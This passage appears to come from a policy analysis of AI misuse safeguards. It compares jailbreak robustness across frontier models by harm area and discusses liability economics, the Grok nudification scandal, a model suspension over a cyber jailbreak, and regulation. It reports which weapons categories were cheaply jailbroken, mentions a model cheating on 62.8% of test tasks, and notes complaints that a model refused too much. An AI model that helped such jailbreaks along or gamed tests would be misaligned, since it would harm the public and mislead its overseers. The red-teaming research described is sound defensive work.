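| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If three in every 1,000 possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them, and an attacker would have to pay for many failed attempts to find one that worked. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that the dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

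The four models' results were much closer without jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues gave each model each of the 360 requests ten times and counted a failure if any answer was harmful. Fable 5 failed on none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on one each, and Grok 4.5 on 15. On direct requests alone, Google's model would have rated as highly as OpenAI's, even though Google's had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and OpenAI's had none.

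The results by area are even more relevant to transfer. For each area, the next table shows how often each of the two weaker systems blocked a direct request before the model began to answer, averaged over the two halves of the request set. It also gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. These costs include confirming that the jailbreak works reliably and allow for near-duplicates, so they aren't comparable with the $58 and $278 above.

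| Area | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biological | 99% | none found; over $14,200 | 82% | none found; over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Google and SpaceXAI evidently had filters aimed at biology, and had protection there that they lacked in other harm categories. If strong protection in biology doesn't extend even to chemical weapons, there is little reason to expect strong protection against hate speech to extend to biology or chemical weapons.

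A comparison with SpaceXAI's previous model supports the same point. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The improvement was apparently limited to biology because that was the only area SpaceXAI worked on.

OpenAI's filters blocked about 90% of direct requests to GPT-5.6 Sol on biology and 88% of those on cyberattacks before the model answered, but only 1% of those on chemical weapons. The model still resisted every jailbreak in chemistry as well, so other layers, such as refusal training or monitoring during the answer, must have protected it there. A model can therefore be robust across several kinds of weapons, but these results can't show how much of that robustness came from everyday safety work.

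### How far to trust the leaderboard

The zeros in biology may be slight undercounts. Timm and colleagues used an automated grader and checked it against human judgements of 600 answers. It rarely called a safe answer harmful, but it missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The misses can't have been spread quite so evenly, since the same method found ten biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, but it may have missed a few in the newer models.

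FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be the most effective kind against strong defences, so the clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that those models are secure. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* recounts that Fable 5 had returned only about two weeks earlier from its suspension over a cyber jailbreak.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the leaderboard isn't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He added that the company tests extensively for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection. Shah has a point about severity, since Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether the instructions were correct or how much uplift they would give.

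That objection explains less of the gap between companies. All four models faced the same requests and the same grader, and a jailbreak counted only if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in an area. If some of those answers were useless to an attacker, the count of 231 would overstate Gemini's true exposure, but the error would have to be very large to bring that count down to zero, the count for its two stronger rivals.

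### What Google's result shows about moderation

Google moderates YouTube and many other services, so it has far more experience of everyday abuse than Anthropic, which runs no platform of that size. Yet Gemini's universal jailbreaks for four of the five areas were easy to find, which suggests that such experience does not automatically protect a company's AI models against catastrophic misuse.

This doesn't prove that a company can be excellent at moderation and poor at preventing catastrophic misuse, because Gemini has also done badly on a test much closer to ordinary moderation. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* asked models to persuade people of harmful ideas, including one about the sexual abuse of a pupil by a teacher. Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with fewer than 10% of such requests. Google's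 previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been improving on this test.

Protecting children from grooming is a core part of trust and safety, and Google has specialists in it. Their knowledge seems not to have reached this model, or at least not in a form that changed its behaviour. So the Google case may have less to do with the difference between slurs and pathogens than with the separation between a platform's moderators and the people who train its models. François and colleagues found that trust and safety is siloed from responsible AI, which would produce this kind of result.

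Google has also shown that it can protect a category when it tries. Biology was the area where Gemini held up in July, and Google had recently added a filter outside the model there. Google's work on probes for cyberattacks had no visible effect, since Google blocked none of FAR.AI's direct cyber requests before Gemini answered. The probes may have covered other products or acted at a later stage, but they did not prevent universal jailbreaks in this test.

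### DeepSeek and the control of political speech

Chinese developers provide another comparison because they must follow strict state rules on political content. A company that keeps its chatbot off forbidden political subjects has had to write rules, recognise sensitive requests and handle attempts to get round the restrictions. It needs the same skills to stop the chatbot from helping people with weapons.

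DeepSeek's models show little sign that the skills carried over. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all of the high-risk biology questions from Marshall and colleagues without any jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* later found the safeguards of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro brittle. A jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on the new model unchanged. Even a basic routine of collecting and retesting public jailbreaks would probably have caught this.

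The leaderboard depended on these weaknesses. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful requests and to work out what a harmful answer would contain. They had three open-weight models rate the requests because closed models often refused.

DeepSeek releases its models' parameters, which weakens the comparison. A developer can filter political subjects in its own app, but not in copies that other people run. DeepSeek may also never have tried hard to block help with weapons, since state rules on political speech create a much more immediate risk for the company. Still, the case shows that a developer can tightly control one kind of content while controlling another very weakly. This is the most likely outcome for a company driven by outside pressure.

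### Few companies and different priorities

There are too few companies for comparisons between them to settle how much protection transfers. OpenAI and Anthropic did better than Google in the persuasion test and on the leaderboard, which could mean that good everyday safety work improves protection against weapons. But if the leaderboard had ranked these three companies at random, Google would still have had a one-in-three chance of coming last.

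A common cause is at least as plausible. A company that cares a lot about misuse will probably spend more on both jobs, and it will do well at both even if neither helps the other. The companies also started at different times. Timm and colleagues point out that the two strongest systems followed more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July.

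Comparing categories within one model avoids most of these problems, because the company, its culture and its general safety training are the same for both. That makes the gap between five hours and ten minutes more informative than any ranking of companies, even though it comes from a single model. In Gemini and Grok, too, one category is far better protected than others. In all three models that category is biology, where companies have put in much of their effort.

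Newer models have changed the rankings again. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 best resisted malicious instructions hidden in material they were processing, with failure rates of 2.3% and 2.5%. Another recent Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated on 62.8% of the tasks in a different test, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither test is about weapons, but they show how poorly one safety result can predict another, even within a company. The tracker also shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

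Grok's position may have moved too. In August 2026, Grok 4.5 entered last in the security index of F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, while Fable 5 entered first. A later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third. A vendor's index is weaker evidence than FAR.AI's or AISI's tests, and F5 doesn't concentrate on catastrophic misuse. But if a company can go from last to third within a few months, its models' robustness probably depends more on what it has recently decided to fix than on how long it has moderated content.

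## Money, law and reputation: whether catastrophic misuse is left short

If a model's robustness depends mostly on what its developer has recently decided to fix, it matters how developers choose which problems to fix. A chatbot that undresses people in photographs draws complaints within hours, while a gap in the safeguards against bioweapons may draw none for years. A standard argument in economics is that companies will spend too little on preventing disasters that would cause more damage than they can pay for. The argument applies to AI, but AI companies' behavior has only partly fit it.

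### What companies spend

The largest published figures come from social media. Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021) puts the company's safety and security staff at 40,000, up from 10,000 five years earlier. In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy for Canada gave the same staff figure but said the company had spent more than $50 billion since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024). The two totals imply that yearly spending rose from under $3 billion to about $12 billion while the number of staff stayed the same, though Meta may have changed what it counts. "Safety and security" also covers more than content moderation.

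AI companies mostly describe their spending as a share of computing. OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total compute to safety reasoning in some recent launches, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. That figure covers checks on images and video as well as on conversations about self-harm and biology, and OpenAI doesn't break it down by type of harm. A breakdown might be hard to produce because biology and self-harm go through the same two-tier system.

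Anthropic's chief executive gives a figure for biology alone. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that the classifiers that block help with bioweapons account for close to 5% of total inference costs in some models. Inference is the running of a finished model for its users. The 5% can't be set against OpenAI's 16%, because one is a share of the cost of serving users and the other a share of all computing during certain launches. (Anthropic's newer classifier design should cost much less.)

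Neither company gives the amount in dollars, but Anthropic's can be roughly estimated. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If half of that had gone on inference and the 5% had applied to all inference, the biology classifiers would have cost about $180 million that year. The true figure could be much lower, because the 5% applied only to some models.

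Staff numbers are just as incomplete. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, roughly an eighth as many people as Meta assigns to safety and security alone. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams, but it didn't say how many there were.

Companies also pool some of their spending on everyday safety. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up ROOST, a $27 million non-profit that builds shared moderation tools for platforms too small to make their own, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

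No leading developer appears to publish how much money or how many staff it devotes to preventing weapons misuse, so outsiders cannot use budgets to show that this work is underfunded. They have to argue it from the companies' incentives and past behavior.

### A company can't lose more than it is worth

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when someone can cause more damage than they can pay for. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because no court can collect the rest. As a business example, Shavell describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

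Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *L* the damage it would do and *W* what the company is worth. The expected loss to society is *p* · *L*, but the company's own expected loss is only

*p* · min(*L*, *W*)

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance a year that someone uses a company's model in an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is $100 million a year.

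The gap affects which safeguards a company would buy. Suppose extra safeguards would cost $80 million a year and halve the chance of the attack. On average, they would save society $500 million a year but the company only $50 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would not buy them. More generally, a company worth a tenth of the possible damage would stop adding safeguards when another dollar spent on them would still save society ten dollars.

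These numbers are invented, and $100 billion is now too low for the leading developers. Anthropic's November 2026 share sale valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It closed its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The next table keeps the chance of an attack at 0.1% a year and varies the other two numbers.

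| Company's worth | Damage from an attack | Society's expected loss per year | Company's expected loss per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1.3 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.3 billion |

For a company as valuable as Anthropic, the distortion is absent in the trillion-dollar case but present for a severe pandemic. For smaller developers, it is large in both cases.

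Anthropic's market value is $1.3 trillion, but victims of a catastrophe could not collect most of it. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and has raised more than $100 billion since. The rest of its value depends on future profits, which a catastrophe might wipe out. Shareholders would then lose the full $1.3 trillion, which gives them a reason to be careful.

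The calculation also assumes that a court would hold the company responsible. The court would have to find that the attacker used the company's model, that the model made a real difference, and that the company should pay for someone else's crime. If the chance of all three findings were one in five, the liability part of the company's expected loss would be a fifth of what the calculation assumes.

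The company's incentive also depends on the legal rule. The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any attack that its model contributes to, however careful it has been. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have, and Shavell found that this gives a much stronger incentive. If a court would regard the $80 million safeguards as reasonable care, the company will buy them, because doing so removes its whole expected liability of $100 million. But that works only if courts can tell what reasonable care is. Few people know what it is for safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons, and most of them work for the developers.

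### Insurance

A company required to insure against the full damage it could cause would pay for that risk every year through its premiums. But Shavell showed that companies with too few assets to pay for the damage have little reason to buy such insurance. For example, if a person with $30,000 insured against $100,000 in damage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

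Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can see how careful their customers are, and to reduce it when they can't. An insurer can check whether a building has sprinklers, but to check a weapons classifier, it would need something like the red-teaming that AISI and FAR.AI do.

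AI companies may also be unable to buy enough insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the practical limit on coverage for one company at about $20 billion. Trout also expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would probably pay for a chatbot's false statement about a refund but not for an attack on a power grid.

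The United States faced the same difficulty with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, it capped the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry could buy. Victims would be paid quickly, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a cap on liability doesn't limit the damage from an accident.

### Competition fixes the failures that customers notice

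Trout had earlier argued that limited assets were the main reason to expect AI companies to take too little care. After looking at the industry in detail, he was surprised to conclude that other pressures mattered at least as much. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident.

He thinks competition is a bigger factor. If a chatbot makes up facts, customers hesitate to rely on it, so the company that solves the problem wins business. This kind of safety work is hard to separate from improving the product, and companies do it without anyone forcing them. Safeguards against a pandemic win hardly any customers and may lose some, since people notice when a filter blocks their work but not when it stops someone else's attack.

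Some of the benefit also goes to rivals. If one company pays for research on better safeguards and publishes it, the others can use it for free. Reputation is partly shared too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that prevents a disaster therefore also protects its competitors, and even a careful developer may suffer for another's mistake.

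Amodei describes a possible prisoner's dilemma. Every company may be better off if they all keep their biology classifiers, but each can raise its profits by dropping its own. In early 2026 he noted that some companies had never installed any and that nothing required the others to keep theirs.

Trout's evidence that catastrophic risks are neglected is weaker than his reasoning. He cites reports of hurried safety tests, and a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" priority when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. That fits his view, but the survey came before the weapons classifiers, and opinions on research priorities are weak evidence of what companies now spend on safeguards. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, though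 it didn't fund the research.

### Grok and the speed of public pressure

Everyday harms are too frequent for any company to treat as hypothetical. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house in one quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Anthropic has no social network, but it also told investors in its prospectus that risks to children could be particularly acute and that it might have to withdraw or retrain a released model at great expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

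Most of the harm still falls on people outside the company. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her, for example, suffers far more than the company whose model produced it. But the company also faces consequences, because she, her lawyer, a journalist and a regulator can all see the picture.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly. By mid-January, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation, and X had restricted the feature.

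Legislators moved quickly too. The European Union added a ban on AI "nudification" apps to its AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. The National Law Review reported in July that the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, until December 2027 or later. Those systems have little to do with bioweapons, but the contrast gives some idea of how much faster lawmakers act on a harm people have seen.

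But the pressure came after the harm. "Nudify" apps were already notorious, and Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for them between November 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. X's owners could have foreseen what users would ask for and released the feature anyway. A company can correct that kind of mistake within weeks, though the victims can't get their privacy back. If its model helped someone start a pandemic, correcting the model afterwards would not stop the spread.

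The scandal also did not lead to better protection everywhere. Public anger about images apparently got the company to fix that problem, but when FAR.AI tested a later Grok model that summer, it still found universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and finding them took few resources.

### How a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the best evidence that pressure can also arise before a catastrophe. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. The officials also heard that several other companies had done the same, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS.

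Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that Anthropic had dismissed the White House's concerns and did not immediately fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. On Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from both models. It had never used that power to restrict an AI model before. The order took effect at once, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

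Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it potentially narrow and complained that the administration had given it only "verbal evidence". The administration replied that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A group of AI experts who supported Anthropic told the White House that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Semafor thought this an awkward defence for a company whose reputation depends on taking dangers seriously.

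After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, so the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. This supports Anthropic's view of the incident, but the analysis is its own. According to CNAS, Anthropic said at the launch that AISI had jailbroken single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and longer tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic still said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model.

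The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the fix was a single filter aimed at the one technique Amazon had reported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the filter raised more false alarms in routine coding, and users had already complained that the model refused too much. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

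Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, monitor the channels for reporting jailbreaks day and night, and let outside researchers submit what they found in Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

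All this happened without an attack, and at an awkward time for a company preparing to sell shares. When Anthropic sold them that autumn, it warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Its revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If the suspension had cut that by a tenth for 18 days, Anthropic would have lost about $160 million, more than the expected annual loss for the $100 billion company in the earlier example.

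So a company can face a large and immediate penalty for weak protection against catastrophic misuse if someone demonstrates the weakness. Such weaknesses are easier to demonstrate for cyberattacks than for biology. Amazon's researchers could show officials a list of flaws and working code, but a biology jailbreak produces pages of instructions that few people can judge and nobody should test.

The penalty also depended on officials' discretion. The order covered only one company's models, and the importance of the evidence behind it is still disputed. That summer, FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's and SpaceXAI's models, which the order didn't cover. Fable 5 was more capable, so a stricter standard for it may have been reasonable. But a developer that can't tell which jailbreaks will get its product banned has a reason to block anything that might embarrass it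 in Washington, which isn't always what would help an attacker most.

CNAS recommends a permanent process in which government experts reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the danger. Its criteria resemble those in Anthropic's draft severity scale but also include whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout long tasks.

### What the law requires

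Governments now regulate both kinds of harm, but in different ways.

| Law | Main duty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assess and reduce the risk of severe harm, including from CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
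| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown | Civil penalties for each violation |
| UK Online Safety Act | Protect users from illegal content, and children from other harmful content | 10% of worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is higher |
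| EU ban on nudification apps | Do not offer them | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |

Laws on everyday harm often require a result that an outsider can check, such as whether a platform removed an image within 48 hours. Laws on catastrophic risk mostly require a procedure. Under SB 53, a large developer has to explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it will do in response, but it largely chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. The EU code goes further, because companies that sign it promise to reduce their risks to an acceptable level. Each company still proposes what counts as acceptable, though the EU's AI Office can challenge its choice.

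There are good reasons for the difference. Nobody can measure how many pandemics a filter has prevented, and a fixed list of required safeguards would soon be out of date. Amodei supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly because disclosure rules do little damage if lawmakers have misjudged the risk. He also thinks it may soon be time for more specific rules on bioweapons.

The penalties in the two American laws are tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so a fine of that size would hurt mainly through publicity. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be far more serious, and is the closest in the table to the penalties for everyday harm.

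Disclosure can still make a company keep its promises. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* separates the framework it uses to comply with SB 53 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. California could take Anthropic to court for breaking the SB 53 framework, but Anthropic can weaken the Responsible Scaling Policy at any time and face only criticism. The harshest action any government has taken over AI misuse, the suspension of Fable 5, relied on none of these laws.

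### Why biology is sometimes the best-protected category

In the tests by AISI and FAR.AI, several companies' safeguards were hardest to break on biology. On a simple reading, the economic argument implies that companies should protect best against the harms that embarrass them every day and worst against bioweapons, so it doesn't predict well where a developer puts its effort.

Part of the explanation is that some developers consider more than their own losses. Amodei writes that the classifiers reduce Anthropic's profits and that the company uses them because it thinks this is right. Readers can fairly discount a chief executive's account of his own motives, and the blogger thezvi thought, after reading the share prospectus, that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But the company paid for the classifiers before any law required them, and it accepted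 a filter on Fable 5 that annoyed many paying customers.

Reputation also works differently for these companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and that story is part of what attracts staff and customers to the firm. So a bioweapons failure would embarrass Anthropic in a way it wouldn't embarrass a company known mainly for entertaining chatbots. Guarding against biological misuse may also be cheaper than guarding against other kinds of misuse, as AISI suggested.

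The best-protected category can still have too little protection. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on preventing scams and $200 million on preventing biological attacks. If preventing the scams is worth $60 million to society and preventing the attacks is worth $1 billion, biology gets four times as much money but falls much further short of what it should get. The argument about limited liability concerns this gap between what a category gets and what it should get. The test results can't settle that argument because they compare how hard the categories are to break without showing how hard each one should be to break.

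### The weakest company

There is no clear sign that work on everyday abuse takes money away from preventing bioweapons misuse at the most careful companies. The shortfall is easier to see when comparing companies. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures and that its own measures might not make up for this.

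An attacker who can try every company needs only one to fail. Suppose three companies each give an attacker a 1% chance of success and a fourth gives a 60% chance. If the four chances are independent, an attacker who tries them all succeeds about 61% of the time. If the three careful companies cut their 1% to 0.1%, at great expense, the attacker still succeeds about 60% of the time. If the fourth company instead cuts its 60% to 1%, the attacker succeeds only about 4% of the time.

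An extra dollar spent on safeguards would therefore do the most good at the company least inclined to spend it. A law that sets a minimum for every developer could make that company spend more, as could an insurer that refuses to cover developers without tested safeguards. More public pressure on the leading companies won't, and neither will their good intentions. Trout favours compulsory insurance limited to catastrophic risks, preferably through a single insurer owned jointly by the big developers, so that each would have a financial reason to inspect the others.

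These pressures are all less effective at preventing misuse of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer may also be small, abroad or unable to pay for even a modest disaster. Shavell's argument applies in full if its model does enough damage, because the company has little to lose and the harm has no upper limit.

Some safeguards, such as screening DNA orders, would hinder an attacker whether they used Claude, Grok or a downloaded model. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no federal rule required these companies to screen orders. Because screening would help whichever model was used, an AI company that paid for it would get little credit and no advantage over its rivals. Screening will therefore probably need public money or a legal requirement.
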